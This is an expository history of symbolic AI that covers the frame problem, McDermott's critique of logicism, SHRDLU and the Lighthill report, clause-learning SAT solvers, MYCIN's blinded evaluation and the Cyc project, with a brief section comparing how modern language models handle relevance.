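Waiting is neither loading nor shooting, so the gun stays loaded, and the shot then kills Fred. The story with the mysterious unloading contradicts the first axiom. For 100 properties and ten actions, the designer writes 100 of these axioms, plus ten that state when each action is possible, instead of almost 1,000 frame axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005) explain in their teaching slides that the aim is a systematic procedure that derives all non-effects from the effects the designer has listed, so that no one can forget a frame axiom. This again assumes that the list of effects is complete. The words "if and only if" build that assumption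 into the logic, while STRIPS left it to the program.

Axioms that are short to write can still be slow to use. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, credits successor-state axioms with solving the representational part of the frame problem but treats inference as a separate problem. A program that wants the full state of the world after ten actions still has to apply 100 axioms ten times, and most of that work only confirms that nothing changed. His own formalism describes each action by how it updates the whole state, an idea close to STRIPS but expressed in logic.

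The technical frame problem is no longer a serious objection to symbolic AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls it "more-or-less solved," even though a full solution must handle simultaneous actions, chance, continuous change and indirect effects. Its author, Murray Shanahan, wrote a book on how to solve the problem, so he is not a neutral judge. But his verdict matches the state of the field, where researchers now have several workable solutions.

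### Knowing what is relevant

Philosophers took up the name "frame problem" for a broader problem, which Daniel Dennett illustrated with a story about a robot that has to save its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second model that deduces the consequences of its actions before it moves. It has just finished proving that pulling the wagon will not change the color of the walls when the bomb goes off. A third model is designed to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, ignoring the thousands of consequences it has found to be irrelevant, when the bomb goes off.

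Reiter's axioms do not help these robots, because a machine can use them to work out what follows from an action only after someone has chosen the properties to describe. Dennett asked how a machine with a vast store of beliefs could find the few that matter now without checking them all. Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking." He argued that we cannot limit in advance what could turn out to be relevant, just as evidence for a scientific theory can come from anywhere. Rules that list the relevant facts for each context do not solve the problem, as Dreyfus had objected, because the machine must first recognize its context, which also depends on picking out relevant features.

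AI researchers had a practical reply, which McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program changes the parts of its model that an action is known to affect and leaves the rest alone, as STRIPS did. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard may then overlook the spoon inside the cup, but people make such mistakes too. This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfect foresight, and it resembles Papert's complaint that Dreyfus asked more of machines than of people. Fodor replied that people do not overlook things at random, and that the hard part for a theory of intelligence is to explain how they usually judge sensibly what to ignore.

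Fodor also attacked the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Turning off the refrigerator then changes a property of every particle in the universe. The example shows that the rule "most things do not change" works only with a sensible choice of properties, which people had made for Shakey. It does not refute the technical solutions, because a logician can state the refrigerator's effect in one line.

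Fast retrieval is not enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after someone has decided that bananas and mandolins are relevant. Shanahan treats this wider problem of determining relevance as still open for anyone who thinks that the mind works by inference over sentence-like representations. The problem is not a threat to engineers who want useful programs for limited tasks, but it counts against the engineering claim because nobody has written a general set of rules for relevance by hand.

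### McDermott gives up logicism

In 1987 McDermott, himself a logicist, published *A Critique of Pure Reason*, an attack on logicism. Reichgelt (1987), summarizing the paper for a journal, listed the leading logicists as Hayes, McCarthy, Bob Moore, James Allen, Jerry Hobbs "and indeed Drew McDermott himself."

The position he was leaving was attractive. Nilsson (1987), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a machine can use a fact stored as a sentence for purposes its designer never foresaw. Hayes had concluded from this idea that researchers should first write down what everyone knows about things such as liquids, containers and falling objects, and worry later about the programs that would use this knowledge.

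McDermott conceded that this work had made little progress, which he blamed on the hidden premise that most of the conclusions one wants are deductions. If that were true, it would make sense to write down axioms before writing a program, because logic would settle what follows from them. But McDermott argued that very few interesting inferences are deductions, and for the rest, the axioms alone do not determine what the machine should conclude. Someone who sees an empty soda cup and infers how it got there has not deduced the cause, since many other causes are possible. People also adopt plans without proving that they will work.

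He then went through the defenses open to a logicist, including the claim that logic is an idealization of thought and the hope that non-monotonic logic would cover the remaining cases. He rejected that hope partly because of the shooting problem and partly because non-monotonic logics are often uncomputable. To use a default, a program must establish that nothing it knows contradicts the default, and no general procedure can do this for ordinary first-order logic. He reluctantly concluded that researchers would have to resign themselves to writing programs without a separate theory of what the programs know.

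*Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), an unsigned file in McCarthy's computer directory that is presumably his own, gives his side of the argument. He agreed that explaining the soda cup takes more than deduction but held that deduction is an essential part of it. In his view, a person making a plan first settles on a simplified model of the situation, which takes other kinds of reasoning, and then does something very like proving within the model that the plan will work. He also reported that his group had already produced two formalisms that dealt with "Fred's death," one of them simple enough to translate directly into a logic program.

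He was right that the shooting problem would be solved, but his notes concede that Hayes's project seemed to him to be on the wrong track, that nobody had yet managed to write down what people know apart from how they use it, and that even toy worlds still posed serious unsolved problems. He thought a suitable formalism would take years and "probably require a touch of genius." He still expected logic to win because it had no competitor, and he bet that anyone who devised another way to express general common sense would end up reintroducing most of logic.

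*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a second unsigned draft from the same directory, gives a stronger answer to McDermott's main argument. It argues that what matters is which inferences a machine could usefully carry out as deductions, regardless of how people make them. A child can see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles without proving it, yet deductive geometry made it possible for a machine to derive this. Researchers could use deduction to check what a computer program does only after they gave programming languages an exact meaning. The draft suggests that common-sense physics might follow after a similarly long effort. The examples are sound, but they come from mathematics and computing, where people can agree on exact definitions, and the dispute was about subjects where they had not done so.

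Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely sided with McDermott and explained more clearly what had gone wrong. He argued that reasoning is something an agent does for a purpose and that it takes effort, whereas logicists treated it as filling in a structure of consequences. Most of the deductions an agent could make are a waste of time. Which ones are worth making depends on what the agent wants, so two agents with identical beliefs might be "competent or comatose, depending on their motivations." This is close to Dennett's problem of relevance, and it explains why adding more axioms would not solve that problem. Doyle thought McDermott was too gloomy about the alternative to logicism, because researchers could still specify a system exactly before programming it, as long as they specified its preferences and plans as well as its beliefs.

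David Israel of SRI was less convinced that there was much to recant. He opened *On McDermott's First Critique* (Israel, 1987) by comparing McDermott to the disillusioned Communist who becomes more hostile to communism than born conservatives are, though he allowed that McDermott was too reasonable to fit the type fully. His first question was what logicism was supposed to be. In 1980 he had already criticized non-monotonic logic for confusing rules of inference with policies for changing one's beliefs. Daniel Bobrow and Mark Stefik of the Xerox research center in Palo Alto thought instead that McDermott had not gone far enough in describing logic's problems. In *Searching Beyond Reason* (Bobrow and Stefik, 1987), they wrote that he sounded like a child who has learned that there is no Santa Claus and hopes someone will find a flaw in the reasons.

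### Relevance in language models

McCarthy's bet on logic now looks lost. Large language models handle much everyday knowledge and express it in a form people can read, and their builders did not have to put logic back in. In 1987 Nilsson had considered storing a machine's knowledge in English, which would have let computers use every existing book. He rejected the idea because English was too ambiguous and too dependent on context, but training on text later made it workable.

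These models also handle relevance differently from Dennett's robots. When a typical language model processes a word, it compares that word with every earlier word in the text and computes a weight for each, which determines how much the earlier word influences the result. Training sets the numbers that produce these weights. The model therefore does check everything it is given, but by a quick parallel calculation rather than a chain of deductions about each item.

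Experiments have found that language models can be misled by irrelevant information and can miss relevant information. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added an irrelevant remark to school arithmetic problems. In one, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average." Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by as much as 65 percentage points, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, lost 17.5. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid one useful sentence in a long text and asked a question that shared almost no words with it, so models could not rely on matching keywords. For example, a model might have to connect a question about who had been to Dresden with a sentence about someone who lives next to the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3 percent of such questions correctly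 with short texts and 69.7 percent when the text ran to about 32,000 tokens. At that length, eleven of the thirteen models tested scored less than half as well as they had on short texts.

Those results come from models that are now well out of date. The software agents of late 2026 select the relevant files, and they often find the few places that a change to a program affects and leave the rest alone. This is the frame problem in its wide sense, in a setting where tests quickly expose a bad choice. The agents still miss things, as people do. Fodor's request for an explanation is harder to satisfy, because training a network that usually picks out the right facts does not by itself give us a theory of how it does so.

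## SHRDLU, the Lighthill report and the explosion of possibilities

While the Shakey team worked with a real robot in California, Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that let people talk to a simulated one. The robot had an arm, a table, a box and some colored blocks and pyramids, all shown on a screen. People typed commands and questions in ordinary English, and the program moved the blocks and typed its answers. The British mathematician James Lighthill admired SHRDLU but did not think its methods would work outside so small a world. He said so in a 1973 report that badly damaged the reputation of AI research in Britain, and he blamed the field's disappointments mainly on combinatorial explosion.

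### How SHRDLU turned English into programs

Winograd printed a long conversation with SHRDLU in his thesis, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971). When the user typed a command to pick up a big red block, the program first moved a green one off it. The user then typed "grasp the pyramid," but there were three pyramids, and SHRDLU replied that it did not understand which one the user meant. Later it listed the contents of the box, which included a blue pyramid, and it interpreted the user's next question about "the pyramid" as referring to that one. The user also defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and SHRDLU built one on request. The program had a vocabulary of about 200 words and took 5 to 20 seconds to process each sentence.

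SHRDLU translated each sentence into a small program and then ran it. In *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Winograd, 1974), Winograd showed what happens to the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid":

1. Find a block.
2. Check that it is red.
3. Check that its height, width and depth are equal.
4. Find a pyramid.
5. Check that the block supports the pyramid.

If a step fails, the program goes back to its most recent choice and tries another object. When it runs out of pyramids, it returns to step 1 for a new block. SHRDLU could use the same five steps to carry out a command, answer a question or test whether a particular object fits the description.

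Actions were programs as well. Suppose the user wants SHRDLU to grasp block B1 while its hand is holding B2. The procedure for grasping checks that B1 is movable and that the hand does not already have it. It then calls a procedure for getting rid of B2. This calls another for putting things on the table, which looks for an empty spot and starts the steps that move the hand there. SHRDLU recorded which procedure had called which and used this record to answer "why" questions. At one point the user asked why it had cleared off a small cube, and then asked "why" about each answer. SHRDLU replied that it had cleared off the cube to put it on a larger one, that it had done that to build a stack, and that it had built the stack because the user had asked for it.

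The program also used facts about the scene to work out a sentence's grammar. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings, since "on the block" may describe where the pyramid is now or where it should go. SHRDLU first tried "the blue pyramid on the block" as a single phrase and immediately searched its memory for such an object. It found none, so it moved the blue pyramid onto the block that was in the box. Bar-Hillel had argued that a translation program would need knowledge of the world to settle ambiguities like this, and SHRDLU had that knowledge only for a world of about a dozen objects.

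### Why success with blocks proved little

SHRDLU could settle the ambiguity by searching its memory because its memory was complete. Winograd had entered the position, shape, size and color of every object, and nothing moved unless the program moved it. If a search found no blue pyramid on a block, there was none. A person reading a newspaper knows only a small part of what is going on, so failing to recall something is weak evidence that it is false.

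Words also had few meanings in the blocks world. If each of ten words in a sentence has two possible senses, there are 1,024 combinations of senses. With five senses each, there are almost ten million. A method that quickly rules out the wrong readings in the first case may be impractical in the second.

Winograd himself described some of these limits in 1974. His example was "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." A listener takes "it" to mean the table if the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, but the bottle if the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish. The listener knows that tools will not mend a bottle, that nobody polishes a broken table, and that people often mention an accident to explain a request. SHRDLU had rules for pronouns, such as preferring whatever the last sentence was about, but Winograd called them a rough approximation of this kind of reasoning.

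SHRDLU was good evidence that a symbol system could combine grammar, meaning and action, but it only weakly supported the engineering claim. No one could tell from the blocks world how many facts about bottles, polish and people's motives someone would have to write down, or how a program would find the relevant ones.

### Lighthill's three categories

The Science Research Council, the main funder of science in British universities, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Its chairman asked Lighthill, a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge with no background in AI, for an independent opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In 1973 the council published his survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He divided the field into three categories.

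| Category | Kind of work | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: Advanced Automation | Programs for practical tasks such as recognizing speech, translating, proving theorems and identifying chemicals | Worthwhile, but results were well below expectations |
| B: Building Robots, also called the Bridge | Robots and programs that imitate human abilities in small worlds such as a tabletop or a chessboard, as a link between A and C | A failure, with no convincing case for continuing |
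| C: Computer-based studies of the central nervous system | Computer models of the brain, perception, memory and language | Worthwhile, especially when researchers stayed close to experimental data |

Lighthill predicted that the field would split within 25 years. Work in category A would join engineering, work in category C would join psychology and biology, and category B would lose prestige and then funding.

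He supported this verdict by arguing that, across the field, programs succeeded when their builders had put in a great deal of knowledge about one subject, while general-purpose programs disappointed. DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, did well because its builders had filled it with chemists' knowledge. The best chess programs had reached the level of a good English club player by using a formula people had devised for scoring positions. In his view, people had supplied the intelligence and the computer only the speed. Dreyfus had made much the same complaint about the General Problem Solver.

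In a postscript devoted to SHRDLU, Lighthill praised the thesis warmly and thought it would help psychologists understand language. But SHRDLU needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a tabletop, and he expected combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject.

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, objected that category B had its own aim, to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behavior, and suggested that the B should stand for "basic" research. He pointed out that SHRDLU rested on ten years of such work, including the programming languages Winograd had used. This was a good reply, because Lighthill had credited SHRDLU mainly to the study of human language while condemning the research that made it possible. Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at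 Edinburgh, compared robots to the wind tunnels in which engineers test theories of flight. He complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans without asking for their views. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, largely agreed with Lighthill and doubted that AI was definite enough to have a funding policy.

### The arithmetic of the explosion

If a program has 10 options at each of 20 steps, a computer that checks a billion sequences a second needs more than 3,000 years to go through all 10<sup>20</sup> of them.

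Faster computers help little, because a machine ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time. Gabriel (2024), a programmer who joined the field in the 1970s, estimates in the talk *AI: Winter of Our Discontent* that a home computer is now ten thousand times as fast as the machines AI laboratories used then, which is enough for four more steps. Reducing the number of options helps far more. If a heuristic leaves 3 options at each step instead of 10, there are about 3.5 billion sequences, and the same computer finishes in under four seconds.

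Lighthill knew that heuristics had this effect. He objected that they contained human knowledge, and he doubted they would be enough once a program had to use a large store of facts. Sutherland thought the first point irrelevant, since finding out how to express such knowledge was part of the research. He called the second almost an act of faith, because nobody could yet know how much heuristics could do.

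### McCarthy's reply and the television debate

McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* also rejected the three categories. He thought AI's main subject was the structure of information and of problem solving, whether the solver was an animal, a person or a machine. A chess player has to look ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors." Lighthill had cited automatic aircraft landing as a success for ordinary engineering. McCarthy replied that those systems relied on radio signals and a clear runway, and that an aircraft landing on an unmarked dirt strip would need AI to tell the strip from a road and to notice any cows.

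McCarthy answered that AI researchers had known about combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that heuristics existed to reduce it. He admitted that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose theorem provers. His reply corrects Lighthill's history but does not answer his main point, since researchers could have known about the problem for twenty years without solving it.

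McCarthy also criticized his own field. He complained about papers that announced a computer had done something new without explaining how the program worked or what anyone had learned from it. He had bet £250 that chess programs would be much better by 1978, and he lost when the Scottish master David Levy beat the best program that year.

In June 1973 the BBC broadcast a debate on the report, held at the Royal Institution in London. Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage, and Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory opposed him. Michie showed film of Freddy, an Edinburgh robot that could assemble toys from a jumble of parts. McCarthy told the audience that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" while trying to raise money for a summer study in 1956. The speakers mostly repeated the written arguments, and nobody appears to have changed sides.

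### What happened to the money

The published report contains no costed recommendations, and Lighthill left out his comments on particular British projects. Its effect on funding was therefore indirect. According to an unsigned overview that accompanies the online text, the report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and at the council that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next large effort began only after a review meeting in September 1982, which led to AI's share of the Alvey Programme, a government plan for computing research.

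Later accounts go further. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their widely used AI textbook that the report led the government to end support for AI at all but two universities. But AI research continued even at Edinburgh, which had the most to lose. Michie had argued that British researchers could not compete without a DEC-10, the American computer that most AI laboratories used. By 1977 David Warren and his colleagues at Edinburgh had one and wrote a fast version of the logic programming language Prolog for it.

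Gabriel also says the report started the first "AI winter," a period when funding and confidence fall, and influenced the American defense agency DARPA. He was a student at the time and cites no documents, and he opens his talk by telling listeners to ask how reliable he is. DARPA already had reason to cut back, because in 1969, four years before the report appeared, Congress had told the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military purpose.

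### Programs that learn from dead ends

The best test of Lighthill's diagnosis is the satisfiability problem, the problem of deciding whether the statements in a set can each be made true or false so that a given list of rules is satisfied. With *n* statements there are 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, so 100 statements give about 10<sup>30</sup>. Engineers can express many problems in this form, including whether a chip design contains an error and whether a timetable is possible.

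SHRDLU dealt with a dead end by going back to its latest choice, without recording what had gone wrong. Sutherland noted in his reply that its programming language made it hard to use the reason for a failure, and that a newer language made this easier. In 1996 João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah of the University of Michigan applied the same idea to satisfiability in a method now known as conflict-driven clause learning. A dinner party shows how it works. Suppose there are three rules:

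- If Sue comes, Tom comes.
- If Pat and Sue both come, Una comes.
- Tom and Una cannot both come.

The program makes four guesses in order: Pat comes, Quinn comes, Ray comes, and Sue comes. The rules now imply that Tom and Una both come, which is forbidden. The program traces the conflict back through the rules and finds that only the guesses about Pat and Sue caused it. It adds a new rule that Pat and Sue cannot both come. It then jumps back to the guess about Pat, drops the guesses about Quinn and Ray, and concludes that Sue stays home.

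A simpler program would go back only one guess at a time and could reach the same conflict for every combination of guesses about Quinn and Ray. With 20 irrelevant guests in between, that could happen about a million times. The learned rule excludes all those cases at once. Modern solvers learn millions of such rules and use heuristics to choose the next guess, often favoring statements that were involved in recent conflicts.

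In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this method on a problem for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a $100 prize. The question was whether one can color every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers of the same color satisfy a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. They proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. There are more than 10<sup>2355</sup> ways to color that many numbers. The researchers split the problem into about a million parts and ran solvers on 800 processors for two days. The proof took up 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it.

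This is strong evidence against the idea that an enormous number of possibilities makes a problem hopeless. It also weakens Lighthill's claim that only programs full of knowledge about one subject succeed, because the same solver can work on chips, timetables and number theory. But people still have to translate each problem into true-or-false statements, and Heule and his colleagues adapted the heuristic that split up their problem.

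The explosion has not gone away, however. Suppose that a program has to put *n* + 1 pigeons into *n* holes, one per hole. Simple counting shows that this is impossible, but in 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution, the style of reasoning behind clause learning, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n* to show it. A basic solver therefore gets stuck on quite small versions of the puzzle. More powerful kinds of reasoning handle it easily, but Stephen Cook had shown in 1971 that a fast method for every satisfiability problem would also quickly solve every problem whose answers are quick to check.

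Lighthill was right that blind search would fail and that nobody would build a general-purpose intelligence in the twentieth century, the furthest ahead he was willing to look. He was wrong to think that people would always have to supply the knowledge that narrows a search. Clause learning finds some of this knowledge automatically. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to judge chess positions by playing against itself, starting from only the rules, although Lighthill had reported that nobody thought learning programs were useful in chess.

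### Winograd changes his mind

Winograd moved to Stanford and spent much of the 1970s looking for better ways to represent knowledge. In 1983 he published a textbook on how computers process grammar. According to LibreTexts' *Symbols and Situations*, he had planned a second volume on meaning, but it never appeared because he no longer believed the approach would work. He had talked with Hubert Dreyfus and had met Fernando Flores, a former Chilean government minister who had become interested in the philosophy of language. The online essay *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* quotes Winograd's explanation that successful communication "depends on the real intelligence on the part of the listener," which the computer did not have.

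*Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), by Winograd and Flores, argues that words have no fixed meaning that a programmer could store in advance, because people always interpret them within a situation and for a purpose. A computer has only the distinctions that its programmer put in. SHRDLU could handle "the pyramid" because Winograd had already decided what counted as a pyramid and which of its properties mattered. Winograd and Flores concluded that computers cannot understand language.

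They also drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger's description of using a hammer. A carpenter driving in a nail attends to the work and normally notices the hammer only when something goes wrong. Winograd and Flores took this as evidence that skilled action does not depend on an internal representation of the tool. LibreTexts also gives Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon's 1993 reply that whether people are aware of a thing is no evidence of whether their brains represent it. The reply is sound, since people are unaware of most of what their brains do. But the argument about meaning is stronger, and it does not depend on the hammer example.

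They advised building tools for people instead of trying to build machines that understand. Flores's company sold a program called The Coordinator, which kept track of requests and promises in office messages. Users themselves marked a message as a request or a promise, so the program did not have to interpret the text.

An example from Winograd's own thesis later became a test of their conclusion. In the preface he pointed out that if councilmen refuse some women a permit because "they feared violence," "they" means the councilmen, but if the reason is that "they advocated revolution," it means the women. Hector Levesque and his colleagues turned sentences like these into the Winograd Schema Challenge, hoping that a machine could pass only by using common sense. By 2019 a neural network was getting about 90 percent of the original set right. Some sentences contained statistical clues that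 made them easier than intended, but current language models routinely resolve such pronouns in ordinary conversation, including the one in the Coke bottle example.

Winograd and Flores were wrong if "cannot understand language" meant that computers would never manage this. Their criticism of hand-written meanings has held up much better, because the systems that succeeded learned from text. Winograd still denies that such systems understand. The abstract for his seminar *HCI Seminar 2/20, Terry Winograd, Stanford, What's up with AI?* describes language models as useful but without "real understanding or intention." In his slides for an October 2025 talk, *What's up with AI* (Winograd, 2025), he added care to a list of things that might separate people from computers, such as consciousness, belief and meaning. By care he meant that people are already involved with things that matter to them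 before they start to reason. A pronoun test could not show whether a machine has care in this sense.

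## MYCIN and Cyc: writing down what an intelligent system needs to know

Lighthill had noticed that programs did well when their builders filled them with knowledge about one subject, and he counted this against AI. His main example was the chemistry program DENDRAL, but the Stanford researchers who built it saw this use of knowledge as a method. They set out to collect rules from human specialists, and the resulting programs became known as expert systems. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes engineers helping experts build a system that other people then consult for advice.

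MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that recommended antibiotics, showed how far writing down knowledge could go in one narrow subject. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc to write down everything that people ordinarily know. Both projects test the engineering claim directly, because people wrote their rules by hand.

### How MYCIN reasoned

Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the organism causing an infection. MYCIN eventually had about 500 production rules for this problem. One of them, in plain words, is that if the organism is rod-shaped, does not hold the dye in a standard laboratory stain and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it belongs to the group *Bacteroides*. Like Luger's toy program for diagnosing cars, MYCIN worked backward. It started from the question of which organisms to treat and prompted the doctor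 for any information its rules could not supply.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how strongly a rule's conditions support its conclusion or count against it. The project needed such numbers because its medical experts kept using phrases like "lends credence to." When two rules support the same conclusion with factors X and Y, MYCIN combines them as X + Y(1 − X). If a second rule also points to *Bacteroides* with a factor of 0.5, it closes half of the 0.4 gap between the first rule's factor and full certainty, giving 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The order of the rules does not affect the result.

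*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the builders' own book about the project, openly describes the formula's faults. Weak evidence adds up too quickly. Ten rules with a factor of only 0.2 combine to 0.89, even if all ten reflect the same underlying fact. Conflicting evidence caused worse trouble. An early version totaled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine fairly strong rules could bring the support to 0.999, and a single contrary rule with a factor of 0.8 would cut the result to 0.199, just below the level MYCIN required to keep considering a conclusion. In about 1977 the team changed the formula, which raised the result in this case to about 0.99.

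The certainty factors also combined how likely a diagnosis was with how dangerous it would be to miss, which a statistician would keep separate. A rule for burned patients gave extra weight to the bacterium *Pseudomonas*, partly because it is a likely cause of infection and partly because missing it is so often fatal. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later recommended replacing certainty factors with belief networks, which record how facts depend on one another and calculate with ordinary probabilities. But the chapter defended the cruder method on the grounds that MYCIN made good decisions with it, and the team had tested this.

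### The blinded test

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its rules about meningitis chose the cases from a county hospital's records. Five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student read the same written summaries that the team used to run MYCIN. They could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. Their eight prescriptions, MYCIN's, and the treatment the patient had actually received made ten for each case.

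Eight outside specialists then judged the prescriptions, which came in random order and in a standard format. They did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. Each judge marked each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The first two ratings counted as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment (out of 10) |
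|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 |
| Average of the five Stanford specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 |

MYCIN's prescriptions also covered the organism causing the infection in every case where that organism was treatable. Three of the five specialists managed this, as did the hospital's doctors, who tended to prescribe several broad antibiotics at once.

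MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, so the result is better evidence that it matched the specialists than that it beat them. The judges also disagreed. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the eight judges had, and the other four marked it unacceptable because they wanted a second drug as well. And people had already examined the patients and decided what to put in the summaries. Within those limits the test was well designed, and it refutes the claim that hand-written rules could never reach expert level in a serious subject.

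### Why doctors never used it

Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. Its builders explain in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that the obstacles were mundane. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour when the shared research computer was busy. Doctors would have had to find a terminal and type in laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. They could not enter an important fact until the program asked for it. Most were also satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics, although studies had found frequent mistakes.

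Active work on MYCIN ended in 1978. Within five years much of its knowledge was out of date, because a new generation of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections. The team applied what it had learned to ONCOCIN, which advised on cancer chemotherapy. ONCOCIN replaced a form that doctors already had to fill in, took five to seven minutes to use, and went into limited use at a Stanford clinic in May 1981. So MYCIN's failure in practice had little to do with its reasoning, except that someone would have had to keep rewriting its rules.

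### Brittleness and the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

A program is brittle if it works well on the problems its builders foresaw, fails on others, and cannot detect which kind it has been given. John McCarthy used MYCIN as an example. When told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of cholera long before then. McCarthy allowed that a doctor would presumably notice the diarrhea and treat it, but MYCIN had no rule for this and did not represent the fact that a patient can die before a treatment works.

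*Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the book by MYCIN's builders, says such systems suit narrow problems with a fixed list of possible answers and a limited vocabulary, where the program needs to explain only a single snapshot of data. The chapter also points out that MYCIN stored every kind of knowledge in the same form. The fact that streptomycin can cause deafness looked no different from the observation that meningitis outbreaks go with crowded housing. Because it had only associations, MYCIN could not reason from causes in an unusual case, as a specialist can.

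Each new subject also required more interviews with experts. This was the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, the slow work of getting what people know into a form a program can use. In 1975 MYCIN had 200 rules for infections of the blood. Most of the 300 rules the team added over the next few years dealt with just one more disease, meningitis.

### Lenat's plan for common sense

Lenat had written two well-known programs that used rules of thumb to search for new ideas, but both eventually stopped finding interesting ones. He concluded that they contained too little knowledge about the world. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that a very large store of everyday knowledge would overcome both brittleness and the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. When specialized knowledge fails, people fall back on more general knowledge. They also learn new things largely by comparing them with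 what they already know, so each addition to the store should make the next one easier.

Their main example starts with a rule that looks harmless: if a doctor asks "Do you have X?" and the patient answers yes, conclude that the patient has X. A conventional expert system accepts the rule and then goes wrong whenever a patient lies. Its builder can add an exception for each embarrassing topic, but will forget some. Cyc was supposed to find the exceptions itself:

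1. Cyc asks what sort of thing an interview question is, and the user files it under "querying."
2. In Cyc's hierarchy, querying is a kind of communication and also involves memory. Communication works only if the listener understands the speaker and the speaker wants to pass on the message. Memory works only if it is accurate.
3. Cyc reverses each of these conditions to get the ways in which an interview can fail. The patient may have misunderstood the question, not wanted to tell the truth or misremembered, and the doctor may have misunderstood the reply.

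No one has to anticipate the specific case of lying patients. The same knowledge about communication would also serve a program about police interviews or job applications, and this reuse was the plan's main attraction. But the designers chose the example, so they could make sure the system had the relevant facts.

Lenat and Mary Shepherd started the work at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas. According to Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*, which reprints an article about Lenat, he expected the project to take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, and he put its chances of success at no better than 20 percent.

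### Assertions, contexts and exceptions

The Cyc team at first planned to encode encyclopedia articles, but soon decided that the system needed the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, you cannot remember events that have not happened yet, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

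Cyc stores each piece of knowledge as an assertion in a logical language. In simplified form, (isa Socrates Human) means that Socrates is a human, and (implies (isa ?X Human) (mortal ?X)) means that all humans are mortal, with ?X as a placeholder. Cyc can deduce from these that Socrates is mortal. The first version of the language used simpler lists of properties and values, but these were awkward for expressing what someone believes or relations among three things, as in "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio." The team therefore moved to full predicate logic with several extensions.

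A well-chosen assertion can save a lot of work. Cyc represented about a thousand occupations, and a single rule made it treat any two as separate unless one was a special case of the other. Without that rule, someone would have had to enter something like a million statements such as "doctors are rarely plumbers."

Most common-sense statements have exceptions, which made the work much harder. For example, people can usually see each other's noses but not their hearts, but surgeons can see a patient's heart during heart surgery, and nobody can see a nose in total darkness. A contradiction makes a system based on classical logic useless, because every statement follows from it. The Cyc team therefore divided the knowledge base, the store of all the assertions, into contexts with their own assumptions, such as that there is enough light and everyone is awake. A statement about noses can be true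 in one context and false in another, and one context could hold the facts of a story about vampires. To use an assertion from one context in another, Cyc has to bring along any assumptions the two do not share.

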